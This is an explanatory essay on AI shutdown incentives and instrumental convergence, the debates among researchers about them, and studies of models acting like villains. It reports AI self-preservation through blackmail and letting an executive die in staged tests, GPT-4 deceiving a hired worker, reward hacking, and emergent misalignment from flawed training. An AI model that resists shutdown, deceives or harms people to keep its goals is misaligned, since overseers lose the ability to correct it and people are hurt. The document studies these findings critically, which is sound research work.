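The figures also show why we can't conclude much from the logic alone. A system resists only if it would gain more by resisting than it would lose, and designers can influence both. The 50-point deduction is an incomplete solution because it covers only actions the designers thought of. The system might talk its operator out of pressing the switch, or copy itself to another machine, and lose no points for either. Omohundro expected a capable system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

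### A machine that is unsure what people want

A different design changes the answer without any penalty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) studies a robot that tries to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot can act at once without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

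Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts without waiting, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person knows which case is true, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting gains 4 points over acting, which is the expected harm that the person prevents.

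Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either well or badly, even if the robot is fairly confident of the outcome.

In the first calculation, a shutdown is only an obstacle and gives the system no information, like a power cut. In the second, it is evidence that the action would have been a mistake, which is useful to a robot whose goal is to avoid mistakes.

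The result weakens when people make errors. Suppose the person in the example gives the wrong answer a certain fraction of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then beats acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. If that chance is 40%, the robot will wait for someone who is wrong less than 40% of the time. But a robot that is 95% sure its action is good will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

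Overconfidence is dangerous in this design, and superior knowledge can be too. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites Garber and colleagues, who extended the earlier game to cases where one side knows something the other doesn't. They found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. A robot that has seen evidence its owner hasn't may expect, sometimes correctly, that the owner will switch it off by mistake.

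A more basic limitation is that the off-switch game shows that a machine built to satisfy human preferences should also be humble, but not how developers can give it that objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind the design, and the first is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to have that objective is itself a difficult open problem. An agent that wants only to close tickets has no reason to wait for its manager's opinion, however unsure it is about what the manager wants.

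Developers of today's language models also don't write a table of values into them, so neither calculation describes what happens inside a current system. The calculations show what incentives a system would have if it behaved roughly as though it were weighing outcomes.

### Dominance, evolution and intelligence

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) is the best-known attack on this line of thought. In it, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then at Facebook, argued that people connect intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors gain status and mates. Evolution also gave animals an instinct to survive. In their view, AI systems have no such instinct unless someone builds it in, because they never went through natural selection.

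Evidence from other animals supports the argument. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is a good argument against the film villain, but it doesn't refute the off-switch calculation, where the system also has no survival instinct and stays on to finish its task. An orangutan's temperament isn't evidence about whether that reasoning is correct. Zador and LeCun also agree with Bostrom more than their title suggests. They write that "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. The independence of intelligence and goals worries Bostrom because the goal could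 be a terrible one, but it reassures Zador and LeCun because they think people will choose the goal.

Steven Pinker's argument has the same structure. *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, expands the objection he made on Edge. He writes that fearing clever machines will enslave us is like fearing that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He adds that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker claims that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and Bostrom again agrees.

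Unlike many critics, Pinker also addresses misalignment directly. He considers machines that flood a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, or that turn everyone into paper clips, and calls these scenarios "self-refuting". They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its instructions meant. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence.

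He is right that a very capable system would understand what people meant, and today's language models already do this much better than the genies in old stories. But his own distinction between thinking and wanting weakens his conclusion. A salesman on commission can understand that a customer wants the cheap model and still sell her the expensive one. In METR's 2025 test, models cheated just as often when the prompt asked them not to, which misunderstanding is unlikely to explain.

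His point about testing is stronger. Companies develop AI gradually and test it before release, which catches many faults but not all of them, as Anthropic discovered with Mythos 5. The disagreement is therefore about how much harm the missed ones could do.

### The exchange of 2019

LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, and several leading researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion, in which the two sides answer each other point by point.

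Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by objecting that LeCun had never addressed the real argument, which is that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and seek power because both would help it make money.

Russell then described a minimal mathematical model. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan is to press the button, however small the chance of interference. Russell stressed, correctly, that nobody had programmed the robot to hate people, want power or fear for its own survival. But even a tiny risk is enough because pressing the button carries no penalty in the model. In the arithmetic above, avoiding a small risk of shutdown was not worth 1 point of effort.

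Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun made five points:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself.
- People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- They would also have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new safeguards later.
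- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent person.
- A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

The first point is correct for a task with a clear end, as the table shows, but many valuable jobs, such as running a company's computer network, never end. Bostrom also imagined a machine told to make 32 paperclips that, if it had no better use for resources, would keep gathering them to check its count again and again. LeCun's case rests mostly on the second and third points. The last two are about winning a fight, so anyone who makes them has already accepted that a fight might happen.

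Zador disputed that harming people would be the robot's best plan, because humans might retaliate or build protector robots. A robot powerful enough to ignore those risks could instead protect itself by, for example, putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. This is a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but Russell answered that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

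LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. He agreed that such a car would be deadly, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He added that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi also asked why anyone would build a machine that didn't share our values, though she called value alignment an unsolved research challenge. Richard Mallah replied that there were too many exceptions to list in any objective, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before getting it right.

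Russell told Rossi, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and cited social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because intelligent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun called the episode unremarkable because people had discovered bad side effects and corrected them, as they do with laws and with raising children.

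LeCun also claimed that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He argued that society created fossil-fuel companies to make profits, and that they outmanoeuvred everyone else in pursuit of that goal. Climate change is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim, although it developed over decades and in public view.

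Towards the end, LeCun listed what he thought both sides could accept. Nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so when bad effects appear, and should be able to do so easily through ordinary interaction. He thought the two sides disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could modify.

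That description of the dispute is fair, but it omits a difficulty. LeCun's remedy is to correct the machine's goals, but Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the things almost any agent has reason to do. A company that changes its mind about clicks only has to persuade its own managers. LeCun's remedy works if the system allows the correction or is too weak to prevent it. In his last comment, Bengio wrote that mistakes used to be limited because the agents making them were limited, and that more powerful agents would leave less time to react.

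One of LeCun's arguments is now outdated. He said essentially no AI system was autonomous, so none could depart from the behaviour it had learned. In 2026, agents work for many hours without human input, and some have broken into other organisations' computers while trying to complete an exercise.

### How single-minded are real systems?

Katja Grace, who takes the danger seriously and has surveyed AI researchers about their expectations, made a more searching criticism in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She asked whether real systems would pursue goals as relentlessly as the argument requires.

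In technical terms, a relentless agent is a utility maximiser, which always chooses whatever scores best on one consistent ranking of outcomes. Such an agent has some interest in anything that could improve its score, including resources that other people are using. Grace accepts that this would make a great many goals dangerous. But no physical system can carry out all the calculations this requires, so every real agent falls short of the ideal. She imagines a range that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to one that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

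Useful systems might fall well short of that extreme. A program could help make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and planning deliveries, without looking for strange new ways to profit. Grace also thinks customers may prefer such programs. If maximisers tend to do damage whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrong, they will be annoying to use long before they are deadly. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising methods.

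Short horizons would also reduce the incentive to seek power. Someone trying to win only the timed chess game in front of her has no reason to gather resources for later ones. Omohundro's chess robot is frightening partly because he assumes it cares about all future games.

The other weak point is the difficulty of taking over. Grace writes that controlling the universe would make it a little easier to find romance, but that it is so difficult and expensive that nobody looking for romance should consider it. Takeover might be easier for an AI than for her, but to complete the argument, somebody has to show that it would be easy enough to be the AI's best option rather than a laughable one. Intelligence alone may not be enough. Individual humans are powerful mainly because they inherit what millions of others have learned, and a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a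 pot of water.

Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and some are far more capable than any individual, yet we don't usually expect them to kill everyone. If there is a good explanation, such as that corporations consist of people or aren't very coherent, the argument about AI should include it and show that it doesn't apply to AI.

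Some of Grace's argument looks weaker than it did in 2022. In one of her hopeful scenarios, companies mostly want tools that turn an input into an output, and agents remain a small part of the economy. Companies have since built agents in large numbers. But an agent that runs errands for a day is not a maximiser, and her question about cost remains open. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she couldn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

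The economist Bryan Caplan rejects a different premise. When Yudkowsky challenged him in 2016 to name the premise he denied, he agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted instrumental convergence outright. He denied that AI would gain abilities very rapidly, and called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since humans aren't automatically nice either. He did expect some dangerous AIs, mainly because governments would build them on purpose. He also wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, and this scepticism about speed has held up poorly.

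The critics therefore share more with safety researchers than the tone of the debate suggests:

| Critic | Accepts | Rejects or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Intelligence does not determine goals | That people would hand over control without testing, or that a brilliant machine would misread its instructions |
| LeCun | Good objectives are hard to design and need updating | That people would build very powerful machines without safeguards or a way to correct them |
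| Zador | Alignment matters, and nobody has solved it | That attacking people would be a machine's best plan |
| Caplan | Instrumental convergence | That AI will become much more capable very quickly |
| Grace | A true maximiser would want control of almost everything | That real systems will be similar enough to maximisers, or takeover cheap enough |

### From useful to likely

Alex Turner, a researcher who had worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, thought the participants in the 2019 exchange had missed the main question. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, which he wrote as TurnTrout, he said they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given their beliefs about what goals a system might have. Philosophers have since taken up a version of that question.

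In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. He imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about, so that any ranking of the possible outcomes is as likely as the same ranking with the outcomes swapped. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal for such an agent. But this often predicts little, because without knowing the agent's goals we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. To take an invented example, an agent might have to choose between controlling a port, which is more useful for some goals, and controlling a laboratory, which is more useful for others.

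It is easier to predict that an agent will seek power if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about whatever outcome it most prefers. The argument is therefore strongest for the extremely capable systems that Bostrom had in mind, and much less reliable for the agents of 2026.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is less sympathetic. He points out that Bostrom moves from "power would help" to "agents will probably pursue it", which is a different claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe also has to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

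He then examines theorems that Turner and his colleagues published in 2021. Their central idea is that a system has only one possible outcome if it is switched off and many if it stays on. Suppose staying on makes nine other outcomes possible, and every ranking of the ten is equally likely. Being off would then come first in only one in ten rankings. By this kind of counting, staying on is better for most possible goals.

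Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states. There the system does things like count sheep, and it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, then by the same counting, most goals favour going there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make systems harmless. But if a sensible system would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would choose.

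He adds that a decent person can harm an old lady in many ways and help her across the road in only one, but the number of bad options doesn't make the person likely to choose one. The choice depends on how the person came to have their values. The logic is sound, but the question then becomes whether training gives an AI good values, and developers can reinforce the wrong behaviour by accident.

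Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a model can understand unstated limits, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

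A second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), applies similar reasoning to off switches. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. In the arithmetic above, an agent that lost 5 points by overruling its operator would get 4 for disabling the switch and 8 for leaving it alone. Thorstad adds that the cases that matter most are those where carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would ruin many goals, such as running a successful chain of cafés, which requires living customers.

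He also describes his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but its preference changes once he asks. An AI could in principle work the same way, wanting to finish its task until someone tells it to stop. Thorstad warns, however, that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, which would give companies a reason to avoid them.

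Defenders of the convergence argument have also made some concessions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal. It responds to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires only bias a system towards particular choices and don't guarantee them. The paper derives the direction of the incentive without assuming how likely different goals are, but acknowledges that predicting what a system will do also requires knowing how strong the incentive is.

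LeCun still expects good design to solve the problem. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes his proposal for "objective-driven" systems, which would be designed so that they could only pursue the goals people gave them, within fixed guardrails. The Decoder reports that he expects machines to have a form of morality one day, and that its alignment will depend on how people define those goals and guardrails. According to the blog post, Bengio would rather build systems that predict the world than agents that pursue goals in it. Either design might remove the incentive to resist, if it worked as intended. But companies currently sell agents whose goals emerge from training, and developers can't guarantee by design that these agents will stay within their limits.

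## Why have some AI models behaved like film villains?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that leading AI models would blackmail a man to stop him from shutting them down. Other models have praised dictators or expressed a wish to harm people after researchers trained them on nothing worse than faulty computer code. These results make it harder to dismiss malicious AI as a myth, because the behaviour is real and resembles that of film villains. Some researchers suspect that the films contributed to it. But a model can act like a villain for several reasons, most of which don't require malice.

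### The blackmail tests

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes tests in which Anthropic gave each model a goal and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. The researchers designed the tests so that the model's only real options were to accept the replacement or use the affair to prevent it.

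Anthropic tested 16 models and found misaligned behaviour in models from different developers, so no single company's methods explain it. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's flagship, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

In a more extreme version, the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models would cancel it when they faced replacement and their goal conflicted with his plans. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

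Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, told VentureBeat that in such cases models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had supplied the threat, the secret and the means of using it, and had removed the alternatives that a real office would offer, such as raising the matter with someone else. Like a crash test result, the 96% figure shows what happens in a staged situation, not how often that situation arises. Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour in real use.

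People tend to drop the qualifications from stories like this when they repeat them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses an older one in which GPT-4 hired a human worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker grew suspicious. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told it on American television as evidence that AI could already manipulate people. The article, citing transcripts, calls his version "wildly misleading" and argues that such stories reveal more about us than about language models. The blackmail tests differ in that Anthropic published the artificial conditions together with the results.

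The models' written reasoning contains little that sounds like hatred. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which the model's goal was to serve American interests. The model reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", called blackmail an ethical grey area, and decided that the stakes justified it. It showed no dislike of the executive, who was an obstacle to its goal. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives a model, as Anthropic admitted after its break-ins of 2026, but nothing else in the scenario suggests a grudge either.

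That logic explains why blackmail could be useful to the model, but not why companies' training had failed to prevent it, when the same models would normally refuse to help a user blackmail somebody.

### A gap in safety training

In May 2026, Kutasov and his colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for blackmail by the company's models: training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills had spilled over into it, or safety training had never covered situations of this kind. They now think the gap in safety training was largely responsible.

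When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, almost all of the safety training consisted of conversations with a user. The models had plenty of practice at responding to users who wanted something harmful, but very little at acting on their own with tools such as an email account. To check whether the safety training was rewarding blackmail, Anthropic ran a small version of it on a smaller model. Rewarding blackmail should have raised the rate of misaligned behaviour, but according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the rate fell slightly and then levelled off.

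Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining filled the gap. They hypothesize that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and then acts as it expects an AI in such a story would.

This fits a wider theory of how AI assistants work. Predicting human text requires some grasp of how different people think and talk, so *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. Under this theory, a user talking to Claude is mainly dealing with that character. Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, say the idea is not original to them and that they don't know how complete it is.

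The theory predicts that small cues about who is speaking should affect behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues found that they did. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The name should make no difference to a system that is only calculating how to stay switched on, but the result would make sense if post-training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude and the model treated the other names as different characters. Even under the name Claude, the rate was still quite high, so mistaken identity can't be the whole explanation.

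The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on invented stories about an AI that behaves well, and then gave it generic chat training. A comparison model got only the chat training. The stories were clearly fictional and had nothing to do with blackmail, yet the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less.

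A larger version combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed a character with good mental habits, such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories made misaligned behaviour 1.3 to 3 times rarer than it was with the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why. The psychological content may matter, or any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have the same effect.

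The improvement also survived further reinforcement learning, which suggests that it wasn't superficial. But 19% is still nearly one run in five, and these were experimental models, so the figure doesn't apply to any product.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Many readers learned of this research from headlines such as *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, on Leistner's article for Euronews, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). These headlines present a suspected cause as an established one. The technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and none of its experiments tested this by removing the science fiction.

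Anthropic is partly to blame for the headlines. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". That claim is firmer than the one in the technical post, and it covers more than fiction, since internet text includes newspaper columns, forum arguments and safety researchers' essays. Futurism complained in *Blame Game* that the company was blaming the internet at large. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic chose the training text and designed the safety training that left the gap. In the X post, however, the company conceded that its post-training "wasn't making it better".

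The success of the good stories is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. If a child's reading improves with a tutor, it doesn't follow that her previous teacher taught her to read badly. The same research also includes remedies that used no stories at all. Here the experiments started from a misalignment rate of 22%, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

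| What the model trained on | Misalignment rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasoning | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

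The advice conversations achieved this with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no chance to misbehave. A model that stops blackmailing people after learning to reason about a copyright dispute may just have learned more about ethics, or learned to apply what it already knew. It is not obvious that the training corrected what the model had learned from science fiction.

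The Next Web's article is more careful than its headline. It calls the explanation plausible but says that whether it is complete "is harder to say". That seems right. Good evidence supports both the gap in safety training and the idea that models fall back on pretraining when they reach such a gap, but the specific role of films and novels is a guess, though a reasonable one.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has entirely avoided blackmail in this test. However, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Newer models may also recognise the test because their pretraining data included accounts of the blackmail study. Kutasov and colleagues used models from before the study's publication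 to avoid this problem.

### A controlled test with four small models

A better way to find out how text about AI affects a model is to control its training text from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than leading commercial models have.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed almost everything about AI, including fictional evil machines such as HAL 9000, which meant discarding 9.3% of the pretraining text. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's described systems that behaved well. Both sets included research papers, news reports, science fiction passages and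 summaries of film plots.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. An AI model had written some of the scenarios from articles about AI safety and the others from textbooks. The artificial documents covered only the situations in the article-based scenarios, so the textbook-based ones tested whether any effect carried over to other situations.

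| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the material about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which supports the idea that what people write about AI makes models somewhat more misaligned. But the filter removed technical reports and stories about friendly robots as well as stories about killer robots, so the result can't be attributed to science fiction in particular.

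The extra documents about misaligned AI had a weaker effect, raising the rate by six points on the questions they were written to match and not at all on the others. A model that picked between the two answers at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time, so a rate of 51% looks more like chance than a preference for misaligned answers.

More surprisingly, the rise reversed after all four models went through the same post-training. The model trained on extra accounts of misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Timing seems to matter, because some of the increase lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

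Marks and colleagues oversimplify when they cite this study as showing that more descriptions of malign AI in pretraining lead to a more malign assistant after post-training. The claim holds for some of the late additions, but the main experiment found the opposite.

The good examples produced by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Many of those documents showed an AI considering the bad option and deciding against it. A model trained on no text about AI has seen no examples of that choice, which may be why leaving the subject out worked less well than covering it thoroughly.

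Even if fiction has done some harm, a developer can counter it by adding its own documents to the training data, which is more practical than persuading novelists to write about nicer robots. In this experiment, adding them lowered average performance on tests of general ability by between two and four percentage points.

The exact figures are tentative because Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The models were also too weak to act as agents and were tested on multiple-choice questions. Choosing a harmful answer on such a test doesn't show that a model would take a harmful action, such as sending a threatening email. Their post-training was also much simpler than what leading companies use.

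### Faulty code and praise for dictators

The models in the blackmail tests had a reason to threaten someone, but other experiments produced hostility with no apparent purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Afterwards, the model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, recommended crimes, and expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

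Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented nearly the same flawed code as material for a computer security course, so the model must have been learning something from the apparent intention behind the code.

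In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect without code, by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong answers about cars for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

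To find the cause, the OpenAI team then used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about two million distinct patterns, and compared the activity before and after the bad training. They strengthened or weakened the patterns that had grown most to see which ones affected the model's behavior. Strengthening a single pattern could make the original, well-behaved GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

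In ordinary pretraining text, this pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine most influential patterns related to sarcasm, satire or fan fiction. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that had learned through reinforcement to give bad advice.

The persona theory suggests why training on bad code could lead a model to talk of world domination. According to the theory, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who provides flawed code without being asked for flaws is more likely than most to be malicious or joking, so the training shifts the assistant toward such a character. A teacher's writing flawed code for a security class doesn't suggest malice or joking. Marks and colleagues compare this to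 the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The theory would also explain why Anthropic had some success against reward hacking by telling models during training that the hacks were allowed.

Nadaf tested part of this explanation on a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers. Before any bad training, he located a set of persona patterns by having the model read identical answers from a speaker described as reckless in one case and careful in the other. Blocking those patterns throughout the bad training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not had the bad training raised its rate as high as 45.4%.

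These numbers are striking, but the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have prevented the broad change by preventing the narrow one. The original contrast between flawed code and teaching material also did not show up in this model's answers. If anything, the teaching material produced slightly more misalignment. All the measurements came from one model.

The cause is still disputed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad in only one way. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the bad training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, which would make the hostility partly confusion. Both accounts could be partly right, and neither requires the model to have developed a grievance.

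This misalignment is easy to remove, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and the hostile answers almost vanished. Retraining on good health advice worked nearly as well. But *Knowingly Wrong* also describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after harmless retraining of this sort, yet it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original bad training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic's 2025 research on models that had learned to reward hack. Standard safety training made them behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents, which is much the same gap as in the blackmail tests.

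Such a model can arise by accident. In the OpenAI experiments, bad health advice was enough when it made up a quarter of the training examples, while bad code had to make up three-quarters. The toxic pattern had already begun to rise when only 5% of the examples were bad and the usual tests still detected nothing wrong. When the team trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but did not become broadly hostile.

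### A minus sign in 2019

A much older accident at OpenAI shows how little it can take to make a language model nasty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers were training a model to write cheerful text. The model's reward was a rating of how positive its writing was, minus a penalty for drifting too far from natural language. The penalty was meant to stop it from getting high ratings for nonsense.

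While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the rating, so that the gloomiest text now scored best. Normally such a mistake ruins a model in an obvious way, because reversing the whole score also turns the penalty into a bonus for gibberish. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, which continued to work as intended. Some invented figures show the result:

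| Text | Rating | Penalty | Intended score | Whole score reversed | With the actual bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 5 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −6 |
| Nasty and fluent | −5 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

The intended score favours cheerful text and a complete reversal of it favours gibberish, but the actual bug favours nasty, fluent text. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

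No one had meant to build a hostile model, and this one had no story about itself, no enemy and nothing to gain. The episode matters because a system that developers have taught to recognise good behaviour has most of what it needs to produce the opposite. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a related weakness in reward models, the automatic graders used in post-training. Training a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful examples from a single subject was enough to reverse its preferences in seven others. A company that used such a grader would reward its assistant for the wrong answers, much as OpenAI did in 2019.

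### Is any of this malice?

A model's hostile behaviour can come from a wish to hurt someone, a role it is playing, or a plan in which the victim is an obstacle. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing the circumstances. A model playing a role should behave differently when the scenario changes, and one following a plan should drop it when it stops being useful. A stable wish to harm would appear under different names and in different settings, persist when the harm achieved nothing else, and be hard to train away.

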